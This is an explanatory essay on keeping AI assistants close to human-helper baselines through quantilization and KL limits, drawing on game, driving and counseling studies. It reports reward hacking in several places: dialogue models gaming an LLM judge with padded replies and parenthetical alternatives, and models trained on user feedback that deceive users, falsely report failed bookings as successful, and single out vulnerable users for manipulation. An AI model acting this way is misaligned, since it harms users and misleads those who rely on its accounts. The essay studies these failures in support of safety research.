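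By that measure, the experiment allowed far more optimization than a cautious quantilizer would. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations is at most 2.3 nats from its imitator, so the experiment is little evidence against it. A 0.5-quantilizer that filters 20 replies separately can reach 13.9 nats, which is between the experiment's two budgets. The reward was much cruder than a good measure of a user's wellbeing. Silence was a simple policy, but not because it earned a high reward, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's assumption that policies with nearly maximal scores are simple to describe.

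Since then, developers have relied less on KL limits. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described all leading language models as KL-regularized in the published version of their paper. But *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that researchers have gradually removed KL penalties from reinforcement learning methods because they restrict performance. Designers therefore can't assume that standard training will keep an assistant's behavior close to that of human helpers.

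### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the helper. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator gives each possible reply the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human with the remaining probability.

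The table shows a made-up case with two equally plausible models of the helper and four possible replies, listed from the highest score to the lowest.

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Average | Pessimistic imitator | 0.2-quantilizer, from average | 0.2-quantilizer, from pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to me instead of your family." | 0 | 2% | 1% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| "You did nothing wrong at all." | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 30% | 20% |
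| "I can tell how let down you feel." | 36% | 20% | 28% | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| "What happened before the shouting?" | 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 84%, so by itself it would ask a human the remaining 16% of the time. If Model A is correct, helpers would never give the first reply. The pessimistic quantilizer never gives it either, but the quantilizer built on the average gives it 5% of the time.

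If the set contains the true helper, the pessimistic imitator never gives a reply more probability than the helper does. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the helper. The same reasoning works for quantilizers. If Q(r) ≤ I(r)/q and I(r) ≤ H(r), then Q(r) ≤ H(r)/q, so Taylor's original limit on harm holds again.

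A quantilizer would also need to ask humans less often than the imitator alone, because it can fill its reply probabilities completely unless the pessimistic probabilities add up to less than q, which is 20% here. But with less human input, it would learn more slowly.

The guarantee holds only if the models that the imitator considers include a true model of the human helper. If the true model's initial weight is w, the chance that it ever drops out of the set is at most α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that is 1%. But designers can't easily estimate w, and no model matches real people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard these requirements as the main weaknesses of their results.

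They also prove that requests for help become rarer, because the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over unlimited time, has a finite expected value. The bound on that value is proportional to 1/α³, so it can be very large. In a simulation, the imitator asked for help much less often than the bound suggests. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight involved a client's request, so it asked for help with about 4% of its choices. If an assistant wrote ten replies a week to each of 500 million users and asked at that rate, humans would have to write 200 million replies a week.

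Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a related result for agents that can make irreversible mistakes. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar situations. Both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, so on average it needs less and less help. This is encouraging for settings with irreversible errors, but the theorem is about learning agents and doesn't provide a ready-made imitator for conversation.

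No practical pessimistic imitator for language appears to exist. The exact method requires far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues call approximating it an open problem. Training several imitators and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the imitators could all miss the same plausible account of what a helper would do.

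Pessimism about the score is easier to achieve. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating replies and found that policies optimized for it did better without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty raised the win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, but also raised the KL divergence from the reference from 11.6 to 114. Such a score could help a quantilizer rank replies, but optimizing for it without a limit on divergence would move the policy far from the human baseline.

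In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if a system can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The objection is less serious for emotional support, which people already give each other, than for curing malaria, an example from the discussion. Someone also suggested checking whether outputs look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary that read "the teacher never answered" would have exposed the silent agent, even though most of its individual tokens were likely under Mixtral.

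## Experiments with agents kept close to human behavior

The agent in the silent-teacher experiment had a KL budget, which is a looser limit than quantilization. Few researchers have tested quantilizers directly, and nobody appears to have published a test of one in a running conversation. The closest attempt is a project at AI Safety Camp (2025), a program of short team research projects. Between January and April, Benjamin Kolb and four teammates compared quantilization with the usual KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Their versions of quantilization did better on both tasks they used, one with many steps and one in which a language model gives a single reply.

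This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team's summary contains no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown, and a single reply is much simpler than a conversation. The team also had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb's proposal for the project, suggested using a base language model, which predicts text in general rather than what good helpers would say.

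Kolb also proposed a way to get a quantilizer out of existing training methods by changing only the score. With β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to H(r) · exp(U(r)). Kolb replaces the score U(r) with

log σ((U(r) − t)/α),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), t is a threshold, and α controls how sharp the threshold is. The new score levels off above t, so the system gains almost nothing by going further. The best policy is now proportional to H(r) · σ((U(r) − t)/α). As α shrinks toward zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for replies above the threshold and 0 for replies below it, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

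The threshold doesn't have to be very sharp. In the ten-reply example, t = 80 and α = 2 give a policy with about the same average score as the 0.2-quantilizer. "Cut her off" makes up 5.6% of its replies, compared with 5% for the quantilizer and 16% for the ordinary KL-penalized policy with β = 7. No reply is more than 5.6 times as likely as it was among the helpers. A developer could therefore get most of the quantilizer's protection from familiar training software, if training finds the best policy.

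Kolb points out that, over a whole conversation, the method matches quantilization only if the system controls everything that happens, and an assistant doesn't control the user. Suppose a blunt joke lifts a conversation's score above the threshold for one user in five and badly hurts the other four, while a kind question does so for one user in ten and hurts nobody. A system that weights replies by their chance of passing the threshold favors the joke two to one, because it ignores how far below the threshold the failures fall. Kolb suggests adjustments for this but expects them to take more work.

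### Carey's three tasks

Carey used a simpler method in 2019. He ranked whole recorded episodes of people playing a game by their proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained an imitator on only those episodes. He compared these quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the episodes and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

| Task | What the designer wants | Proxy score | Human episodes | What the maximizer did |
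|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish line quickly | How far right the car is | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball | In-game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

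Carey recorded the Mountain Car episodes himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper episodes. The pinball episodes came from a public collection of people playing Atari games. Carey tried q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true reward in all three tasks. The human data accounts for most of this advantage, though, since the plain imitator did slightly better than the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Milder filtering there made little difference.

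Quantilizing worked in Hopper because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean selected good episodes. The maximizer pushed lean far beyond anything people did, and the robot fell over. For a quantilized assistant to work in the same way, the helpers' replies that get more approval must also tend to be more beneficial, even if this isn't true of replies that no helper would give.

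In theory, Video Pinball should have been the best case for quantilizers. Trapping the ball can only lower the true reward, so this was the only task where Carey's theorem gave them a useful guarantee. But the theorem limits how much a quantilizer can lose, which doesn't imply that it will do better than imitation. The theorem also applies to an exact quantilizer, while Carey had only a sample of human play and neural networks that learned an approximation of the episodes he selected.

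At q = 0.01, the pinball quantilizer had about four episodes to learn from, compared with about 38 in Hopper, and it had to learn from images of the screen. Lowering q didn't reliably raise even the in-game score, so the networks evidently hadn't learned what the better players were doing. In Mountain Car, lowering q raised the proxy score but not the true reward, presumably because a player who lingers on the right-hand slope collects more of the proxy than one who finishes quickly.

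Carey's method would be easy to apply to an assistant. A company could rank recorded counseling conversations by client rating and fine-tune a model on the top tenth. Ranking whole conversations also avoids the compounding that comes from filtering each reply. But the company would need 100,000 recorded conversations to get 10,000 for training, and it should first check that the highly rated ones helped people more.

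A model fine-tuned on filtered data can also still write something bad. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) compared this kind of fine-tuning with a method that learns from recorded text which word choices lead to high rewards. Both learned to write Reddit comments under four reward functions based on toxicity or upvotes. The second method never produced an undesirable comment under three of the four, while the fine-tuned model occasionally did. An assistant that scores its own drafts before answering has an advantage here because it can reject a bad draft unlike any training example, provided that draft gets a low score.

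### Human-like play in chess, Go and Hanabi

Game researchers have done much more work on a related idea. They train an imitator on human games and use it as an anchor, a policy that a stronger system must stay close to. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in four games.

For chess, their anchors were existing models that imitated online players, each trained on roughly 10 million games between players of similar strength. For Go, they trained an anchor on about 73,000 professional games. They added a search that looks ahead at possible moves and estimates who would win. The search explores the anchor's likely moves first, which approximates maximizing the expected result with a KL penalty. The table shows how often each system's first choice matched the move a person made.

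| Players | Imitator alone | Best setting with search | Search with the weakest anchor tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With some settings, the agent won more than 90% of its games against the imitator alone and still predicted human moves better than the imitator did. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, a similar method greatly improved play while predicting human moves at least about as well.

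Optimizing a score made the systems more human, although the usual worry is that it will make them less so. This happened because the imitators played worse than the people they had learned from. The chess imitator for players rated 1900 was hundreds of points below them on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Strong players plan ahead, and a model that only predicts the next move captures little of that planning. Search restores some of it. The gain in accuracy was largest for the strongest chess players, which fits this explanation.

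An imitator of counselors could have a similar weakness. A counselor may ask about a client's sister because she plans to suggest a letter ten minutes later, while the imitator has learned only that counselors often ask about sisters. Selecting drafts by a good score might then bring the assistant closer to real counselors. In chess, however, the search is for winning positions, which the players also want. A search for approval several turns ahead could instead find ways to make a user easier to please.

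### Diplomacy, where other players have to understand the agent

Diplomacy is closer to conversation than chess is, because players have to cooperate. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and do best with allies. In the version these researchers studied, players can't talk and can signal only through their moves.

Jacob and colleagues gave their agent the same type of objective as in RLHF, with a human imitator as the reference and λ as the strength of the KL penalty. They tested it in games against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves.

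Even the search without a penalty considered only moves to which the imitator gave a high probability, up to 30 per player on each turn. It played well but much less like a person. Restricting an agent to options that people might choose therefore doesn't keep its behavior human if it can take the best one every time. Best-of-n has the same weakness when n is large.

The penalty gave a similar advantage in games with a mixed group of other agents. The λ = 0.001 agent averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for a search agent without the penalty, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The imitator alone averaged 7.9%.

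Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the anchor during training as well as during play. Their agent, Diplodocus, trained by playing against copies of itself (self-play). It drew λ from a range of values, so that it learned to expect players who varied in how predictable they were. It used a low λ when choosing its own moves, which gave it more freedom to play well while still expecting others to behave like people.

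Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. This is the best evidence from any of these games that an anchored agent can do well with real people.

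An earlier agent, DORA, had learned by self-play with no human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game against agents that played like people. Starting DORA's training from a human imitator helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that its behavior still drifted away from what works with people. Developers of assistants also start with a model of human text, and they have increasingly dropped the KL penalty during later training, so the human starting point may not keep the finished assistant close to human behavior.

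The anchor served a different purpose in Diplomacy than it would in an assistant. People use only some of the many possible conventions for cooperating, and the anchor helped Diplodocus behave in ways its partners could understand. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example of such a convention, since agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. The anchor didn't have to guard against a misleading score, because the final count of territory was the real goal. An assistant would need that protection, since it can be understandable and still flatter its users.

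### Thirty minutes of human driving

A driving experiment comes closer to the case where people know things that the score leaves out. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers with a reward of +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward didn't cover following distance, yielding or cutting in.

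The researchers first trained an imitator on a small sample of recorded human driving. They then trained a new driver by self-play, with a KL penalty that kept it near the imitator. Self-play supplied about 63 years of simulated driving. For comparison, they also trained drivers by self-play alone and tested SMART, a system trained mainly by imitation. The table shows how often a driver caused a collision in 10,000 new scenarios, in which the surrounding traffic repeated recorded human movements.

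| Human driving data | Self-play with a human anchor | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | not tested | 1.6% |

Self-play without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of scenarios, and 30 minutes of human data cut that rate by about two thirds. More data hardly helped.

The anchored drivers also kept larger gaps, yielded at intersections and stopped rushing. They took 64 steps on average to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for the drivers without an anchor. The anchored drivers' collisions were also less severe. Only 2.0% of their at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23.3% for the drivers without an anchor. The 2.0% represents only about one collision, so the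 exact figure is unreliable, but the difference is large.

The drivers learned from people to leave space for other cars, even though nobody wrote a rule about it, and a helper baseline should bring the same kind of benefit. The anchored drivers also did much better than the imitators they were anchored to, so they hadn't simply copied people's mistakes.

The anchor also had drawbacks. In recorded traffic, anchored drivers left the road in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenarios, about twice as often as drivers without an anchor. With only 10 minutes of human data, they had more collisions overall, including those they didn't cause. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, the anchored drivers' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

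More human-like behavior also wasn't always safer. On a measure of realism, self-play alone scored 0.680, the anchored drivers scored 0.725, and SMART scored highest at 0.755, but SMART caused more collisions than the anchored drivers. Similarly, an assistant that sounds exactly like a counselor could be worse for its users than an assistant that sounds a little less like a counselor.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their drivers against recordings, in which the other cars don't react, and against simple simulated traffic. They leave open how well the results carry over to real roads. An assistant tested against recordings would talk to a user who sends the same next message whatever the assistant says, which would hide most of the ways an assistant can change someone.

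The driving agents needed little human data, but that probably doesn't carry over to conversation either. The researchers could easily simulate years of driving and detect collisions. Training an assistant this way would take simulated users who react like real people and a way to detect when a conversation has hurt someone. Personal problems are also more varied than traffic.

### Two directions of staying close

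The driving penalty differs from a quantilizer's cap in a way that matters for conversation. KL divergence averages over the first of its two distributions, which is the agent in the RLHF and Diplomacy objectives but the human anchor in the driving study.

Putting the anchor first penalizes an agent mainly for leaving out things people do, and the penalty is infinite if the agent never takes some action the anchor takes. But the penalty barely rises when an agent occasionally does something no driver would do, a weakness it shares with the usual training of imitators. A quantilizer, by contrast, never gives a reply that is missing from its baseline, but it can drop any number of replies that helpers do give.

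Jacob and colleagues used one direction in Diplomacy and, in effect, the other in chess and Go, and they didn't find the exact form critical. It could be critical for an assistant, because most of the damage in the earlier example of the dependent user came from the quantilizer leaving out certain replies. A designer could both cap how much more common any reply becomes and set a minimum share for important replies that score badly. For example, if the assistant must give every reply at least half as often as helpers do, the gentle challenge "How might it have looked to her?" keeps at least 2.5% of the probability. The minimum share lowers the average score.

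Dialogue agents can earn high rewards with text that isn't human language at all, so *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) proposed a curve that shows the highest task reward a system reaches at each level of closeness to human language. Plotting such a curve would be a good way to compare assistants, since a single score can't show how far a system moved from human language to reach it.

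However, the curve measures closeness by perplexity on human text, or how well a model predicts what people wrote. This mostly detects human replies that the model is unlikely to give. If a system gives a terrible reply 10% of the time and otherwise matches people perfectly, its perplexity on 20-token replies rises by only about half a percent. A designer would also have to look at what the system writes and estimate how often human helpers would write it.

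### Conversations with a score that the system can game

Some conversations can be scored as clearly as a game. In a visual dialogue task from *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, an agent asks questions about an image and loses a point for every turn in which the image is still hard to identify from the dialogue. In one version, it loses two more points for each question that gets only a "yes" or "no." Emotional support has no equivalent of identifying the image, so developers score it by people's approval or another model's judgment.

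In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained dialogue models on ratings from a small language model acting as a judge. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat details from the conversation and ask needless clarifying questions. Some copied recent turns word for word or put several alternative replies in parentheses, apparently so that one of them would get a high rating. The researchers blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the models learned new tricks. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training.

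A helper baseline would prevent some of these tricks better than others. Hardly any human helpers offer alternative replies in parentheses, so a quantilizer would hardly ever offer them, however highly the judge scored them. But counselors do repeat what clients say and ask clarifying questions. If they do one of these needlessly in 10% of replies and the judge rewards it, a 0.1-quantilizer could do it in every reply.

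The most direct study of training on users' approval is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned good feedback. For example, they encouraged harmful choices that users were already inclined to make and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

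Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers tried two safeguards: continuing safety training alongside the training on feedback, and having another language model filter out problematic replies. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

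Neither safeguard resembled a helper baseline, because neither compared the model's replies with what good human helpers would have said to the same user. A filter can remove only the harm it detects, so training favors harm the filter misses. A limit on the density ratio, by contrast, doesn't depend on detecting harm.

Such a limit also works better than an average when a system singles out a few users. Suppose an assistant treats 98% of users exactly as helpers would. With the other 2%, it always uses a kind of manipulation that helpers use in one conversation in 1,000. The KL divergence is about 6.9 for those users but only 0.14 averaged over everyone, which could easily go unnoticed. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations could use that manipulation in at most 1% of its conversations with those users, because its limit applies to each user separately.

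That protection depends on accurately predicting what good helpers would say to those users. An imitator trained mostly on conversations with other people has to extrapolate, and its predictions are likely to be worst for the people who are easiest to harm.

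## Records of real helpers as a source for the baseline

An imitator needs examples to learn what good helpers say. The ideal record would show many trusted helpers answering the kinds of messages that users send an assistant, and what happened afterward to the people they helped. Everyone in the record would have agreed to this use. None of the main sources comes close to this ideal, and private conversations between friends leave almost no record that a designer could use.

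### Counseling sessions and crisis calls

Researchers can't access most real therapy sessions because they are confidential, so some datasets are made from videos instead. Two of these datasets cover motivational interviewing, a style of counseling in which the counselor draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking.

The first dataset has 259 sessions. According to *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), trained annotators rated 155 as high quality and 104 as low. *Estimating Quality in Therapeutic Conversations* (2025) reports that the compilers found the sessions on sites such as YouTube and Vimeo, and that the dataset is available for non-commercial research. A company would need further permission to train a commercial assistant on it, and clients who let a counselor post a video did not thereby agree to its use in building a chatbot.

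The second dataset, AnnoMI, has 133 conversations. Its creators obtained explicit consent from the owners of the videos, which *PhilHumans* (2024) describes as professionally produced demonstrations of therapy. This consent gives AnnoMI a better legal basis than the first dataset, but *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) points out that actors play the parts. Nothing happens to a fictional client after a bad session, so AnnoMI can't show how often counselors do harm.

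Peer support platforms have records of real conversations. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) analyzed 734 chats from 7 Cups, where people in distress write to peer "listeners". The researchers got the chats by collaborating with the platform. Listeners probably resemble friends more than therapists do, but they are still strangers to the users. The chats also don't show how the users were doing a month later.

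Researchers sometimes monitor calls to crisis lines, which handle the most dangerous conversations. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content* (Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues) describes how observers in California filled in a rating form during live calls. They left out callers under 18, callers who didn't speak English, and counselors who weren't taking part in the evaluation. Ratings like these can help a designer estimate how often helpers make mistakes, but a model meant to imitate helpers can't learn to write replies from them.

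### Forum answers and advice columns

Public answers are much easier to get. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026) drew on CounselChat, a collection of users' questions with answers from licensed therapists. It also cites a study of 12,513 Reddit posts and 70,429 responses, an average of between five and six per post. Having several answers to the same message is valuable because building a helper baseline requires knowing how common each kind of reply is.

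However, people on a forum choose which posts to answer, so the records omit those who would have listened quietly or had nothing useful to add. Advice columnists also choose which letters to print, and they write partly to entertain other readers, which may favor blunt verdicts. Neither group usually has much of a conversation with the person asking, so these sources provide little evidence of what a helper would do on the tenth turn.

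AI has also altered the text in some datasets of human helpers. Badawi and colleagues report that AI converted the transcripts in one of their other two sources into questions and answers, and helped rephrase the sessions in the other. They consider the original meaning intact, but the exact wording matters for a helper baseline. Rephrasing might turn a counselor's curt remark into a kind one, and the record would then understate how often counselors are curt.

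### Replies that clinicians write for the purpose

A company can avoid many of these problems by asking experts to write replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with OpenAI's mental health work by writing ideal responses, rating the model's responses, or giving other advice. Consent is simple because the clinicians know what they are writing for, and no client's secrets are involved.

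An ideal response is what a clinician thinks someone should say, which may be better than what she would say at the end of a long day. But nobody sees how a client reacts to it. One ideal response per message also doesn't show how probable different replies are. Even if 170 clinicians answered the same message, a kind of reply that 1% of clinicians would give would have about an 18% chance of not appearing.

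The experts also disagreed about whether a model's response was desirable, reaching the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. A helper baseline can represent this disagreement, for example by giving each of two rival replies a probability of one half. Disagreement is a bigger problem for measuring harm, because someone has to decide which replies count as harmful.

None of these sources includes what friends tell each other in private. People could donate their message histories, but their friends would have to agree too, and arguably so would anyone they discussed. The people willing to do this might be unusual. A designer could instead ask volunteers what they would tell a friend, but people may imagine giving wiser advice than they actually would. In practice, a "helper" baseline would mostly contain advice from professionals and strangers.

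### How often human help does harm

The limit on a quantilizer's harm depends on how often the human helpers cause harm, which the largest studies measure per course of treatment. In *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021) asked people who had finished therapy for anxiety or depression in specialist services in England whether the treatment had caused "lasting bad effects". Researchers had asked the same question in an earlier survey of 14,587 patients, who received most of their treatment outside specialist services.

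Other researchers have used broader definitions. *Negative effects of psychotherapy* asked a random national sample about specific experiences. The most common experience was the return of unpleasant memories, which can be a normal part of therapy. *Influencing Factors and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Side Effects in Psychotherapy* asked 370 therapy clients about seven kinds of side effect, including whether therapy had made their problem worse.

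The main evidence on single calls comes from *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), for which Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centers. Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007) quotes a press report by Christopher Shea on 1,431 of the calls. According to the report, helpers were rude or screamed at the caller in 76 of these calls and told four callers that they might as well kill themselves.

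The last column of the table gives the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer that samples in the same unit researchers used to measure the harm, whether that is a whole course, a whole call or a single message.

| Who received help | What counted as harm | Measured per | Rate | Limit at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English patients, earlier survey | Lasting bad effects | Course | 5.2% | 52% |
| English patients, specialist services | Lasting bad effects | Course | 14.1% | None |
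| Random national sample | Any negative effect blamed on treatment | Course | 56.6% | None |
| 370 therapy clients | Therapy made the problem worse | Course | 8.6% | 86% |
| Crisis line callers | Helper screamed or was rude | Call | 5.3% | 53% |
| Crisis line callers | Helper said they might as well kill themselves | Call | 0.3% | 3% |
| 7 Cups users | Message coded as inappropriate | Message | 1.5% | 15% |

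These limits are worst cases, but they are far too weak to be reassuring. For two of the definitions, they allow harm in every case.

The rates are uncertain. Only 14.8% of the people McQuaid and colleagues contacted replied, and younger people, men and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to reply. Some patients who blamed their treatment might have become worse even without it. The 5% and 57% figures also differ largely because researchers counted different things.

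A rate per course is hard to convert into a rate per reply. Suppose a therapist gives 200 replies in a course of therapy, and each lasting bad effect comes from a single reply. A rate of 5.2% per course would then mean one harmful reply in about 3,800. But patients in the specialist services were more likely to report bad or neutral effects if they felt they had the wrong number of sessions or were referred at the wrong time, or if they hadn't discussed their progress with their therapist. These are correlations, but they suggest that much of the harm doesn't come from any single reply.

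In the 7 Cups data, coders marked 224 of 14,797 listener messages (1.5%) as inappropriate, but these would affect 31% of chats if no chat had more than one. Marking a message as inappropriate doesn't establish that it hurt anyone.

Omissions are even easier to miss, because a reviewer who looks for harmful sentences won't find them. In about half of the crisis calls (723 of 1,431), the helper never asked whether the caller was feeling suicidal, so a 0.5-quantilizer over whole calls could omit the question almost every time. In 33 calls, someone appeared to be attempting suicide during the call. Helpers tried to send rescue in only six of those cases. In some of the others, they didn't try because the caller had ended the conversation.

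Crisis lines also do much good. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025). Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls. But good average results don't tighten the limit on harm.

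### Ruling out rare harms

Suppose helpers do serious harm in a fraction p of their replies. The chance of finding no serious harm in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p (the rule of three). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 replies with no harm in any of them. At two minutes per reply, a clinician would need 1,000 hours to review them. If the clinician finds one harmful reply, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Either review would show only that a 0.1-quantilizer does serious harm in at most one reply in 1,000.

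Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied the rule of three to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. By that rule, the failure rate could be as high as 0.5% of all conversations. Only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm, so the failure rate among people who needed crisis resources could be as high as 39%.

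Software can do some of the reading. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to flag risky conversations, and it wrongly flagged only 5 of the 594 safe ones. A screener for harmful replies with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 250 out of 30,000, and clinicians could then read only the flagged replies. The model also caught all six risky conversations, but six is so few that the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches starts at 54%. If a screener caught only 54% of harmful replies, a designer would need about 55,000 replies instead of 30,000.

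The 30,000 replies must also be independent, but replies from the same helper are correlated. If one helper in 1,000 has a dangerous habit, a record of 100 helpers has a 90% chance of missing that habit, no matter how many replies each helper contributes.

Designers also need separate rates for the situations that matter most. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If human helpers received the same mix of messages, designers would need 60 million messages to collect 30,000 replies to those with such signs. Crisis lines would provide that many replies from far fewer conversations. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, suicide came up in 56.5% of calls, although it was imminent in only 1%.

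Deaths are even harder to study. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* examined the introduction of 988, the US national crisis number, in July 2022. Crisis lines in the states that had been missing the most calls began answering more of them, but the researchers detected no fall in suicide deaths. If the effect of a national service is that hard to detect, the effect of a single kind of reply will rarely be detectable.

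### Choosing good helpers

A designer would naturally leave out the helpers who scream at callers. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model judge that might do this sorting. It rates therapists' skill and flags unsafe behavior, such as giving medical advice. The paper tests the judge on the 133 AnnoMI conversations, of which 110 were already labeled high-quality and 23 low-quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill was 0.41 in the high-quality conversations and 0.13 in the low-quality ones. The judge flagged medical advice in 7% of the high-quality conversations and 48% of the low-quality ones. Keeping only the high-quality conversations would cut the overall rate of flagged medical advice from about 14% to 7%.

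This was an easy test. AnnoMI's labels come from the titles and descriptions of demonstration videos, although Huang, Chbeir and colleagues call the conversations real therapy sessions. A counselor demonstrating what not to do is much easier to spot than a tired one who is slightly too agreeable. Even the good group's 7% is uncertain by 5 percentage points either way.

Sorting can also create a false impression of safety. Suppose 1,000 helpers each do harm in one reply out of 1,000 on average, and the designer reviews 500 replies from each. About 61% of the helpers will have no harmful replies among those reviewed. If the designer keeps only these helpers, their reviewed replies will contain no harm, but they are no safer than the others. The designer has to measure the chosen group again, using replies that weren't used to choose it.

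Measuring again matters even more if clients' ratings decide who stays. Choosing the top-rated half of helpers is a kind of quantilization with q = 0.5, and it can double the rate of harm if flatterers get the best ratings. A 0.1-quantilizer built on that half could do up to 20 times as much harm as the original group.

A rate from one organization may not apply to another. Mishara and colleagues found that the quality of help varied greatly between crisis centers. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% across ten centers, so a center may have few serious mistakes because it gets easier calls.

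### How an assistant's job differs from a helper's

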